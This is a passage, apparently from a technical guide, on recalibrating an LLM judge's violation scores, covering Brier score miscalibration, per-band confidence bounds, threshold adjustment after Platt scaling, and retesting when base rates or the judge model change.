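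The team should also compare the miscalibration part of the Brier score before and after the adjustment, using the same outputs and subtracting the amount expected by chance. Here it falls from 0.140 to about zero. The total Brier score is less informative because most of it comes from uncertainty that recalibration can't remove. In Phelps and colleagues' simulation with an event rate of 0.22% and overly extreme scores, five of six methods had the same Brier score to three significant figures, although their typical errors differed by up to a factor of two.

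These intervals are still wide. Podkopaev and Ramdas give a guarantee that covers all bands at once. With four bands and 95% confidence, the observed rate in a band of $N$ outputs is within about $1.7/\sqrt{N}$ of the true rate. That margin is 24 percentage points for 50 outputs, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 1,150 outputs in each band. The lowest band needs its own held-out labels too, because a good result for high scores doesn't show how many violations the judge misses.

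As in the worked example, the decision threshold has to change with the scores. Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on other tasks but kept the threshold at 0.5. Many scores fell below the threshold, which raised the average decision loss from 0.507 to 0.728.

The team has to repeat the test when the traffic or the judge changes. If the violation rate rose from 1% to 2% and nothing else changed, a score of 0.50 that was correct at the old rate would have to become 0.67. For a new judge model, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first running it on a fixed set of cases from the same domain. If the scores have only shifted, recalibration is enough. If the order of the cases has changed, the team has to rescore the cases, and if the new judge no longer separates good cases from bad ones, the team shouldn't use its scores.
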